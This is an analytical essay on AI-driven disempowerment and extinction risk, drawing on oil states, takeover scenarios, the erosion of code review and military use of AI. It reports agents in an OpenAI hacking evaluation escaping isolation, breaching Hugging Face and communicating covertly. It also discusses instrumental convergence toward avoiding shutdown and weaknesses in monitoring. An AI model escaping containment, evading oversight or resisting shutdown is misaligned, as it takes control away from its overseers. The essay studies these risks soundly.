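No democracy requires voters to have a job, and a majority who had lost their wages would have good reason to vote for a share of the profits from AI. But an old worry is that the right to vote depends on economic power. On this view, democracy spread because industrial workers could organise and stop production, so it might not last if they could no longer do so.

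Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power through their ability to destroy things. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay, though they hope for something far less drastic. They compare the change to exercise, which people once got from their work and now have to get at the gym. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected in a comment that viruses endanger people more than they endanger machines. If the threat did work, governments would also have a strong motive to watch, confine or reduce their populations. The objection is persuasive, because a population that is useful only for the damage it can do is not secure.

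In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money or can affect their hold on power. A government that lives on income tax gains when its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools and roads, runs honest courts and supports entrepreneurs. Companies offer good pay and perks because skilled staff could leave. AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason, and states would instead live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their products.

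In education, for example, Drago and Laine accept that most parents would still want a human teacher. But a state would have less reason to pay for one if educated citizens no longer brought in more tax, and parents without wages couldn't pay either. A state that taxed its AI companies to support the unemployed might also fall behind a less generous rival. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards the share that some governments get from oil and minerals.

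The second reason holds as long as there are elections. Politicians build schools to win votes as well as to raise revenue, and they spend generously on dementia care, which doesn't make anyone more productive. The argument is therefore strongest for autocracies, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Oil states provide some evidence on whether a democracy can survive once its government has an income that doesn't come from its people.

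### What oil states show

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Michael Ross wrote in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that developing countries with oil were 50% more likely to be autocracies than those without it. If 40% of the countries without oil were autocracies, for example, 60% of those with oil would be. The pattern has exceptions, and countries with oil differ from the rest in other ways that might explain part of the gap. The gap seems to have appeared only around 1980, after governments in developing countries took over revenues that foreign companies had previously collected.

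Research on oil discoveries comes closer to showing cause and effect because it follows countries over time. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. Norway, the usual example, had been a stable democracy with honest officials since 1905, more than sixty years before it found large amounts of oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

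Yet Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its citizens, because oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine, and most of the rest still depends on a working population. Norway can also tax oil companies' profits at 78% because the oil fields can't move to another country. AI profits could be harder to tax, since data centres wear out quickly and their owners can build the next ones elsewhere.

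Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell 94%, from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell 59%, from 263 to 109, which was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

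The figures come from Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, who attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and they used schools and hospitals to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also tested this explanation on oil-rich and oil-poor states worldwide, comparing how welfare changed in countries that did and didn't face attempts to overthrow the system. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, add that sharing a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can set it off. Rulers may therefore have good reason to share generously, whether they already fear a revolt or want to prevent one.

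Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last, because a ruler can withdraw benefits once a threat has passed. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect AI to make revolts easier to suppress. If rebellion made Oman generous, a state that nobody could overthrow might behave more like Equatorial Guinea. Evidence from oil states can't settle this, because all of them have needed human soldiers and police.

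The Gulf states also complicate the claim that people are safe because others need their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have few political rights, while the small minority of citizens receive generous benefits. The governments look after the group whose labour they need less. Citizenship, family ties and the need for loyal supporters evidently matter too. But supporting a small group of citizens is relatively cheap, and their rulers might be less generous if the same oil revenue had to support fifty times as many.

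AI differs from oil in other ways, some worrying and some reassuring. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to educate people for what comes next, whereas AI could go on improving. Oil states also sell to foreign customers who still have jobs. But many oil states were poor and undemocratic when they struck oil, while several of the countries leading in AI are rich democracies. And a few companies might not collect most of the profits from AI. Imas compares AI to electricity, which every business uses without giving power companies much political influence. If many firms sold similar AI models at low prices, the gains would spread through the economy, and no government could fund itself by taxing a handful of AI laboratories.

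### A few people, or AI systems

Political power could pass from most people to a few owners and officials, or from people to AI systems. The owners and officials would hold power if they could get the AI systems to do what they wanted. If the systems didn't obey, or nobody understood the economy well enough to give useful orders, AI would hold power instead.

The evidence from oil states is relevant only to how power becomes concentrated among people, because oil has no goals of its own and human rulers decide who benefits from it. Trammell and Patel's forecast is also about human heirs, and The Intelligence Curse is mostly about human rulers and owners.

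Beren's argument about AI systems draws on the history of aristocrats losing their position to industrialists, who were people and could buy land, sit in parliament and marry into the old families. That history shows that owners can lose out peacefully when the economy changes, but not that something other than a person can take their place. AI systems cannot legally own property today. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, asks why anyone should assume that humans would keep most of the capital once machines were multiplying without limit. For people to lose it peacefully, either the law would have to recognise AI owners, or AI would have to gain control of assets that still legally belonged to people.

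AI is more likely to gain control of companies by managing them than by owning them, since shareholders already leave most decisions to managers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a kind of company that people would own and AI would run. Each company would have a digital certificate that its AI manager used to sign contracts and spend money, so that courts could trace every action to a human owner. The owners would keep the profits, and the AI manager would choose and supervise the other AI systems that did the work. How much control the owners had would depend on how well they could notice and correct a manager that stopped serving them. Unlike the history of oil and land, research on AI alignment can help to show how well they could do this.

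Beren concedes that companies have little reason to build AI that works for itself, because a system that follows instructions is more useful to them. He expects independent AI to come from accidents, from people who want to cause harm, or from owners who allow their systems a little more freedom each year. The concentration of income and power in a few people requires only obedient AI and unequal ownership, so that danger is much better supported. The two dangers also call for different protections. Giving every citizen shares would spread wealth among people, but it wouldn't help much if AI managers ignored their shareholders. Requiring a human to approve every important decision might keep AI under control, but it wouldn't prevent a dictatorship, because the dictator could be the human who approves.

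## Whether these paths could end in extinction

People who lost their income and political influence would still be alive, and most accounts of economic irrelevance barely explain what would then kill them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the step to extinction as a claim that needs its own argument. They distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild the knowledge, industry and institutions that a viable civilisation needs. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even rich, but they have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

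A disaster that killed seven billion of the world's eight billion people would not be extinction. It would leave about as many people as were alive in 1800. Some of them would live on remote islands or grow their own food, and anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain how they would die too. Permanent disempowerment does not require a disaster, but a century without control would not count if people could still regain it.

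Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into a part that involves a catastrophe and a part that doesn't:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would have a 10% chance of leading to extinction, collapse or disempowerment. Together these give a 2% chance of one of those outcomes. If there is also a 5% chance that people gradually lose control for good without such a catastrophe, the total "existential risk" is 7%. The chance of extinction is less than 2%, because the 2% also includes collapse and disempowerment.

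### Competition for land, energy and food

In Barnett's example, a field could either feed people or power machines, which suggests how people might begin to go hungry. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) extends this scenario to show how almost everyone could die. Critch also wrote the production web story, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

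In their scenario, robots become common at work and at home, and many people come to regard them as friends. More and more countries give them legal rights. By 2030 robots are earning and spending on their own account, and they soon outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels bring in more money than crops, so landowners cover their fields with them. Pollution that harms people but not machines gets worse. Hungry people protest, but they have neither money nor votes to back them up, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve within a few years. The dates are surely too early, but the order of events matters more. For the story to end in extinction, four things must happen:

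1. People's incomes fall behind the price of food, and they have no other claim to it.
2. The machine economy grows until it wants nearly all usable land, including poor land.
3. Governments allow this, or can no longer prevent it.
4. People who grow their own food lose their land too, or pollution poisons it.

How soon the machines would need so much land depends on how fast energy use grows. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and solar panels covering all the land on Earth might supply about 5,000. Energy use would reach that level in nearly 190 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in 21 years if it grew by 30%.

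Governments could intervene at several points by reserving farmland, guaranteeing everyone a ration, limiting toxic pollution, or refusing to let machines own property and vote. In the story, legislatures have to grant robots these rights deliberately, in one country after another. Protecting people would cost such a rich economy little, since crops now take up only about a tenth of the world's land. As Christiano argued about the production web, AI that served its owners would make sure they had food. This route could therefore lead to extinction only after absolute disempowerment, when nobody who cares whether people live controls the land.

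Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling birth rates, which they consider less urgent because killing is more abrupt. Even if every generation were half the size of the one before, humanity would take about 33 generations, or nearly a thousand years, to shrink from eight billion people to one. That leaves centuries to reverse the trend, if people still control how they live.

### Smaller harms that add up

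Many writers on AI and extinction imagine a single, extremely capable system causing a sudden, total catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many lesser harms weaken the economy, politics and the military over a long period. Eventually, a shock that they could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

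A power grid shows how damage can build up unseen. Suppose five power stations share a demand of 400 megawatts and each can supply up to 100. If one fails, the other four can still meet demand and nobody's lights go out, but the grid has no spare capacity left. If a second fails, the remaining three would each have to supply about 133 megawatts, more than their limit, so they shut down as well.

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI cuts off electricity across three continents, financial markets crash, and riots spread.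 Countries can't organise a joint response because each is struggling with its own crisis and people no longer trust what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

For this to happen, several systems must deteriorate at once, faster than people can repair them, and a shock must then hit them all. People could intervene in almost any of these systems, even if nobody agrees about the larger danger. An electricity company can keep manual controls, a government can store food, and a bank can limit automated trading. Jedlička's complaint about missing feedback applies here, because a long blackout on one continent would probably frighten the others into protecting their grids. Distrust might weaken that response, but extinction would require it to do so nearly everywhere.

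Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why nobody could survive or rebuild. The pandemic reached almost every country, and most economies recovered within a few years. People who depend least on power grids and banks would lose least if those systems failed. Her scenario includes laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and an engineered disease released during a war is a more plausible cause of extinction than the collapse itself. Without something like that, her argument supports collapse much better than it supports extinction.

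### Powerful systems deployed in a hurry

Companies or governments in a race might also deploy very capable AI before making sure of its aims. Kasirzadeh summarises two ideas behind the fear that this could be fatal. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. In an example made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might stop it, or because it can make paperclips out of them.

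The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that took over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has now helped to prove it without seizing resources, so a difficult goal doesn't always lead an AI to do that. But a mathematician guided Claude's approach, and Minsky's machine had no such supervision.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that to be dangerous through its own actions, a system would need relevant abilities, freedom to act without approval, access to things that matter, the ability to keep operating, and skill at planning around obstacles. The safeguards around it would also have to be weak. A system that excels at mathematics but can only answer questions has little direct effect on the world.

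For this route to end in extinction, developers must build such a system without ensuring that its aims are safe, then deploy it or use it internally. The system must escape detection or resist being shut down. It must also have the means to kill everyone, and either a reason to do so or no reason to preserve what people need to live. Developers can test a system before deployment, restrict its access, monitor it and turn it off. Each of these precautions takes time or makes the system less useful, so competition gives developers a reason to skip them. After a takeover, people would have few ways to intervene, although a system that controlled everything might leave them alone.

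Some of the middle steps happened on a small scale in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody intended this and the agents were trying to solve the test. They had also begun communicating with each other through internal software, as OpenAI's agents had already done in May.

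*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

The incident is good evidence that AI can break out of an isolated environment, coordinate with other AI and go unnoticed for days without being hostile towards people. It is weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to get a test result, and OpenAI says the protections it uses in its products would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe.

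Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions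 stayed the same.

Limited ability is a poor long-term protection, because companies are working as hard as they can to make their models more capable. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR also found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. While METR was collecting its evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

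Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, explained this by saying that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must develop advanced AI first.

### Who would be responsible

Critch and Tsimerman use the word "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and they classify it by who intended to kill. If nobody did, it is unintentional, as in the story of the solar panels. Otherwise the intention belonged to a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI system. They tell a story about each:

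- **States.** Governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. One small violation triggers a larger response, and leaders can't back down without looking weak.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and hopes to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
- **Individuals.** Small groups who want humanity to die rehearse their attack in a detailed simulation of the world until they have removed the flaws.
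- **AI systems.** A social media AI obtains more general abilities and seizes power with another system. Once they no longer need people to run the economy, they harvest all living things for materials and fuel.

Critch and Tsimerman count the killing of nearly everyone as intended even if the killer meant to kill only some people. They borrow this rule from criminal law, where a murderer is also guilty of murdering a bystander hit by mistake.

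But intention is a narrow test of responsibility. If a company rushed out an unsafe system that then decided to kill people, the intention would be the AI's under the taxonomy, though most courts would want to know why the company had released it. In the solar panel story, nobody intends the famine, but it happens because lawmakers gave machines the vote and landowners replaced the crops. So many people share responsibility that perhaps none of them would feel obliged to stop.

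A writer can easily skip the step from most people dying to everyone dying. Of these stories, only the one about AI systems harvesting living things clearly leaves nobody alive. The others end with most or almost all people dead, which Sienicki and Sienicki would not count as extinction unless something also killed the survivors.

### Long chains and common causes

Sceptics can object that each route requires many things to go wrong in succession, so extinction could be very unlikely even if each step is as likely as not. If a route has five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is about 3% (0.5⁵).

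The arithmetic is correct, but people often judge each step separately and forget that the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense AI race. In a race, developers skip tests, officials overlook warnings and rivals refuse to cooperate, so each step has an 80% chance. Without a race, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over the two cases, every step still looks like an even bet, but the chance of all five is

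0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 16%.

A common cause can also lower the risk. If the second step were a frightening accident that led governments to act, the probability of each of the last three steps might fall from 50% to 25%.

| Assumption | Chance of all five steps |
|---|---|
| Each step has a 50% chance, whatever else happens | 3% |
| Even chance of a race; steps 80% likely with one, 20% without | 16% |
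| Even chance of a race; steps 90% likely with one, 10% without | 30% |
| An accident at step two halves the chance of each later step | 0.4% |

Having several routes also raises the total risk. Three unrelated routes with a 3% chance each would together have about a 9% chance. The number of steps also depends partly on presentation, since a sceptic can divide the same route into more steps than a pessimist would. The objection is a good reason to distrust a vivid story, but showing that the risk is small would require evidence about how the steps affect one another.

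Some sceptics dispute a particular step instead. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI could keep improving itself without human help. He accepts that some systems already improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but compares this progress to biologists' attempts to create life in the laboratory. After seventy years, biologists can make many of a cell's components but can't assemble them into a cell that sustains itself. He also argues that great scientific discoveries create new concepts, and asks what target a machine could be optimising when it invented calculus.

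This is a reasonable warning against treating progress on the parts as proof of the whole. But AI can speed up research while people still supply some of the ideas, as METR believes is already happening at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says AI could become very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it matches enough of them. Neither the competition for land nor the collapse Kasirzadeh describes depends on AI that improves itself without human help.

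### What the estimates refer to

Published estimates of AI risk often describe different events. In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). That remark gives no numerical probability, and it refers to a takeover, which could leave people alive.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

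The BBC observed, in a story carried by Vesti.bg as *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, that Hubinger did not explain in detail how everyone would die. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that such warnings might partly be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason for caution about motives, though warning that the industry may kill people could also deter investors.

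Surveys cover more people but can be just as hard to interpret. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In another group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second possibility is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the wording or the choice of respondents must have made much of the difference. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, and the answers are now three years old.

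Nobody can check such numbers the way people check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from AI that did not exist until recently.

Surviving the next decade wouldn't show which risk estimate was right either. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction over ten years at 10% and another at 1%, and you think each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, your confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both thought survival likely.

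Forecasts of earlier steps are easier to test. Researchers can record how often AI agents escape from isolated environments, how long developers take to notice, and whether companies delay a release when a test goes badly. A takeover that left people alive would also be visible, so it should be clear by the end of 2029 whether the event Christiano warned of has happened.

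## How strongly people are pressed to adopt AI so far

Most routes to economic irrelevance or worse depend on the claim that those who adopt AI displace those who hold back. For the claim to hold, adopters must gain something, and those who hold back must lose customers, jobs or territory as a result. By late 2026 adoption has gone far enough to test parts of this claim, and the gains are much better documented than the losses.

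People may adopt AI because someone in authority orders them to, because they fear a rival, or because they like the product. Adoption statistics can be identical whichever reason applies, but the remedies differ. An executive can easily withdraw an order, whereas fear of a rival usually lasts until the rival holds back too. People who adopt AI because they like it will probably keep using it even if nobody else does.

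### An order to double output

The most detailed evidence comes from software companies, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record much of what they do. Many have told staff to use AI. In late 2025 Meta was aiming to have AI agents assist with 55% of code changes in some groups, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

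*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify and Coinbase, then examines another company closely. In June 2025 that company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The paper uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

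Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but it barely changed when the email ordering developers to use AI arrived. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use and had roughly doubled after nine months. The order raised output mainly by prompting many developers to start.

The researchers estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and subtracting the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. With two stricter methods, the estimated average effect of adoption was 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They also checked whether developers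 were gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had become larger.

The pressure to adopt AI would differ even within this company. AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by 12% in code begun before 2022, a gain that could have been due to chance. A team maintaining an old program might have lost little by waiting to adopt AI.

Of the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 never used either of the company's two main AI tools, though some of them may have left before the tools arrived. The researchers used these 113 developers to estimate what would have happened without AI. They measured output but not pay, promotion or dismissal, so the study does not show whether not using the tools harmed anyone's career.

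### What happened to human review

The order was about output, but its largest side effect was on code review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table below applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
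| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were doing more careful reviews than before, yet the number of changes that no person reviewed had risen ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes on its own.

This resembles Critch's story of company directors who give up meetings with their AI chief executive because the meetings slow the company down. The engineers had a target for output but none for the depth of review, so they cut back on review. This loss of human checking required only an internal target, not a threat from a rival.

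Whether it did any damage is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix for the same project than a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss faults that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Programmers disagree about how much code review people should do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck to AI's promised gains, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its extreme by instructing its AI agents that humans must not review code.

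Google DeepMind has kept people more closely involved. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or edit them, and a person checked every change before release. These figures come from *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A single correction could be enough for a change to count toward the 88%, so the figure does not show how much of the work people did.

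The share of changes that DeepMind's staff handed over completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would reach half in spring 2030 if it kept growing by the same number of percentage points each month, or around January 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two observations are too few to tell which path is more likely, but September's figure of 88% not handed over completely could be out of date fairly soon.

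### Much more code, slightly more software

A company that produces twice as many pull requests has an advantage only if they lead to something its customers want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next.

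AI had a large effect on the early stages of software development and a much smaller one on the later stages. The figures below cover developers who used all three generations of tools: software that completes a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

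| Measure | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that one can't easily replace the other. Suppose AI-written code and human effort start out equally important at some stage. With this elasticity, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

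Customers seem to have gained even less. More new applications have appeared in three of the four online stores studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A larger share of new applications found hardly any users. Perhaps many were poor, or people need time to find the good ones.

A 30% increase in releases is a much weaker threat to a firm that holds back than the 180% suggests. But a rival that releases 30% more software may still take the firm's customers, especially if the releases are better or cheaper. The study could measure quality only indirectly, and it leaves out software that companies make for their own use. The advantage has also grown with each generation of tools, since line completion alone raised releases by only 10%. If agents learn to review and launch software as well, the remaining bottleneck could disappear.

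Some companies adopted AI before it had any measurable benefit. He and colleagues note that programmers liked the early tools even where researchers found little or no effect, and that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI in one experiment. Competition cannot have rewarded these companies for extra output they did not produce, so fashion, curiosity and hope for later gains better explain why they adopted AI.

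### Fear of rivals at the leading laboratories

Companies that build AI are the most open about fearing their competitors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called staying at the frontier "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a joint statement by AI leaders, including the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

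Such statements are evidence of what executives believe, and the spending suggests they mean it. But blaming rivals is also a way for a company to excuse itself. The statement is more credible because its signatories wanted society to have the option of delay, which could cost them money.

It is harder to tell how far a laboratory would fall behind if it stopped using AI in its own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, but the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Google DeepMind's index of its models' abilities rose about 30% faster after April 2026, but the difference could be due to chance, and in October the company reported no significant acceleration from AI.

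Six weeks later Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent leap in new models to AI's help in building them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that in the four weeks after the company launched Argon, code submissions rose 30% and reversals fell by a third, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. That is a short period, and Pichai had no comparison group. None of these figures comes from a laboratory that tried holding back, though the laboratories may well be right that doing so would hurt them.

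### Workers who had no choice

Call centres show what can happen to workers after employers adopt AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

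By contrast, the industry association in the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, says that contact centres and other firms doing outsourced office work added about 60,000 workers in 2025 ("AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?", The Straits Times, November 2026).

Both figures could be right. Companies may be closing call centres in rich countries and moving some of the work to cheaper ones, as they did before chatbots. The Philippine figure also includes other office work, which could have grown while call centres shrank, and an industry association has reasons to sound confident. Revelio's evidence fits the view that AI is replacing workers, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and the fall was only about one in nineteen jobs.

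Even a much larger fall in call-centre jobs would not show that those who hold back from adopting AI lose out, because the workers who lost their jobs did not make that decision. Their employers did. Job losses are evidence about the next step in the argument, which is whether adoption leads to harm. To test the claim about firms, someone would have to find call centres that kept their human staff and see whether they lost contracts.

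### A thousand targets in a day

Soldiers have little choice about their equipment, so most AI adoption within an army results from orders. It is harder to tell whether the commanders had a choice, since an army that waits for human judgement might lose to a faster one.

The war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 is the most serious test so far. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

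The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web in June 2026.

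Of the three suggested causes, only too much reliance on AI would make the system central, and even then the speed of the campaign might have mattered more than the quality of the software. Planners can rely on outdated information without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed old maps and databases. If officers at Minab ignored a warning, someone had already noticed the problem, and the failure was in how the officers responded.

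A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Spending an hour checking each one that day would take 42 people working around the clock. An army could easily find 42 people, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets well before the war, so the pace does not prove that anyone rushed. But Amodei's assurance establishes little by itself, because a human can make every final decision and still have too little time or information to catch a mistake, much like a programmer who approves a change without comment.

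The war is weak evidence that competition forced the Americans to move so fast. These reports do not show that they would have lost a battle by taking another day over doubtful targets. Striking quickly can protect an attacker's forces by destroying missiles before the enemy launches them, but that argument applies much more to a missile launcher than to a building that might be a school. A war between equally advanced armies would test the claim better, but there has not yet been one in which both sides relied on AI this much.

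### States adopt faster when power is spread out

The evidence on states goes back much further. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about two centuries. Adoption came in waves, with many countries adopting many technologies faster at the same time. Milner and Solstad wanted to explain these waves rather than why one country or technology was faster than another.

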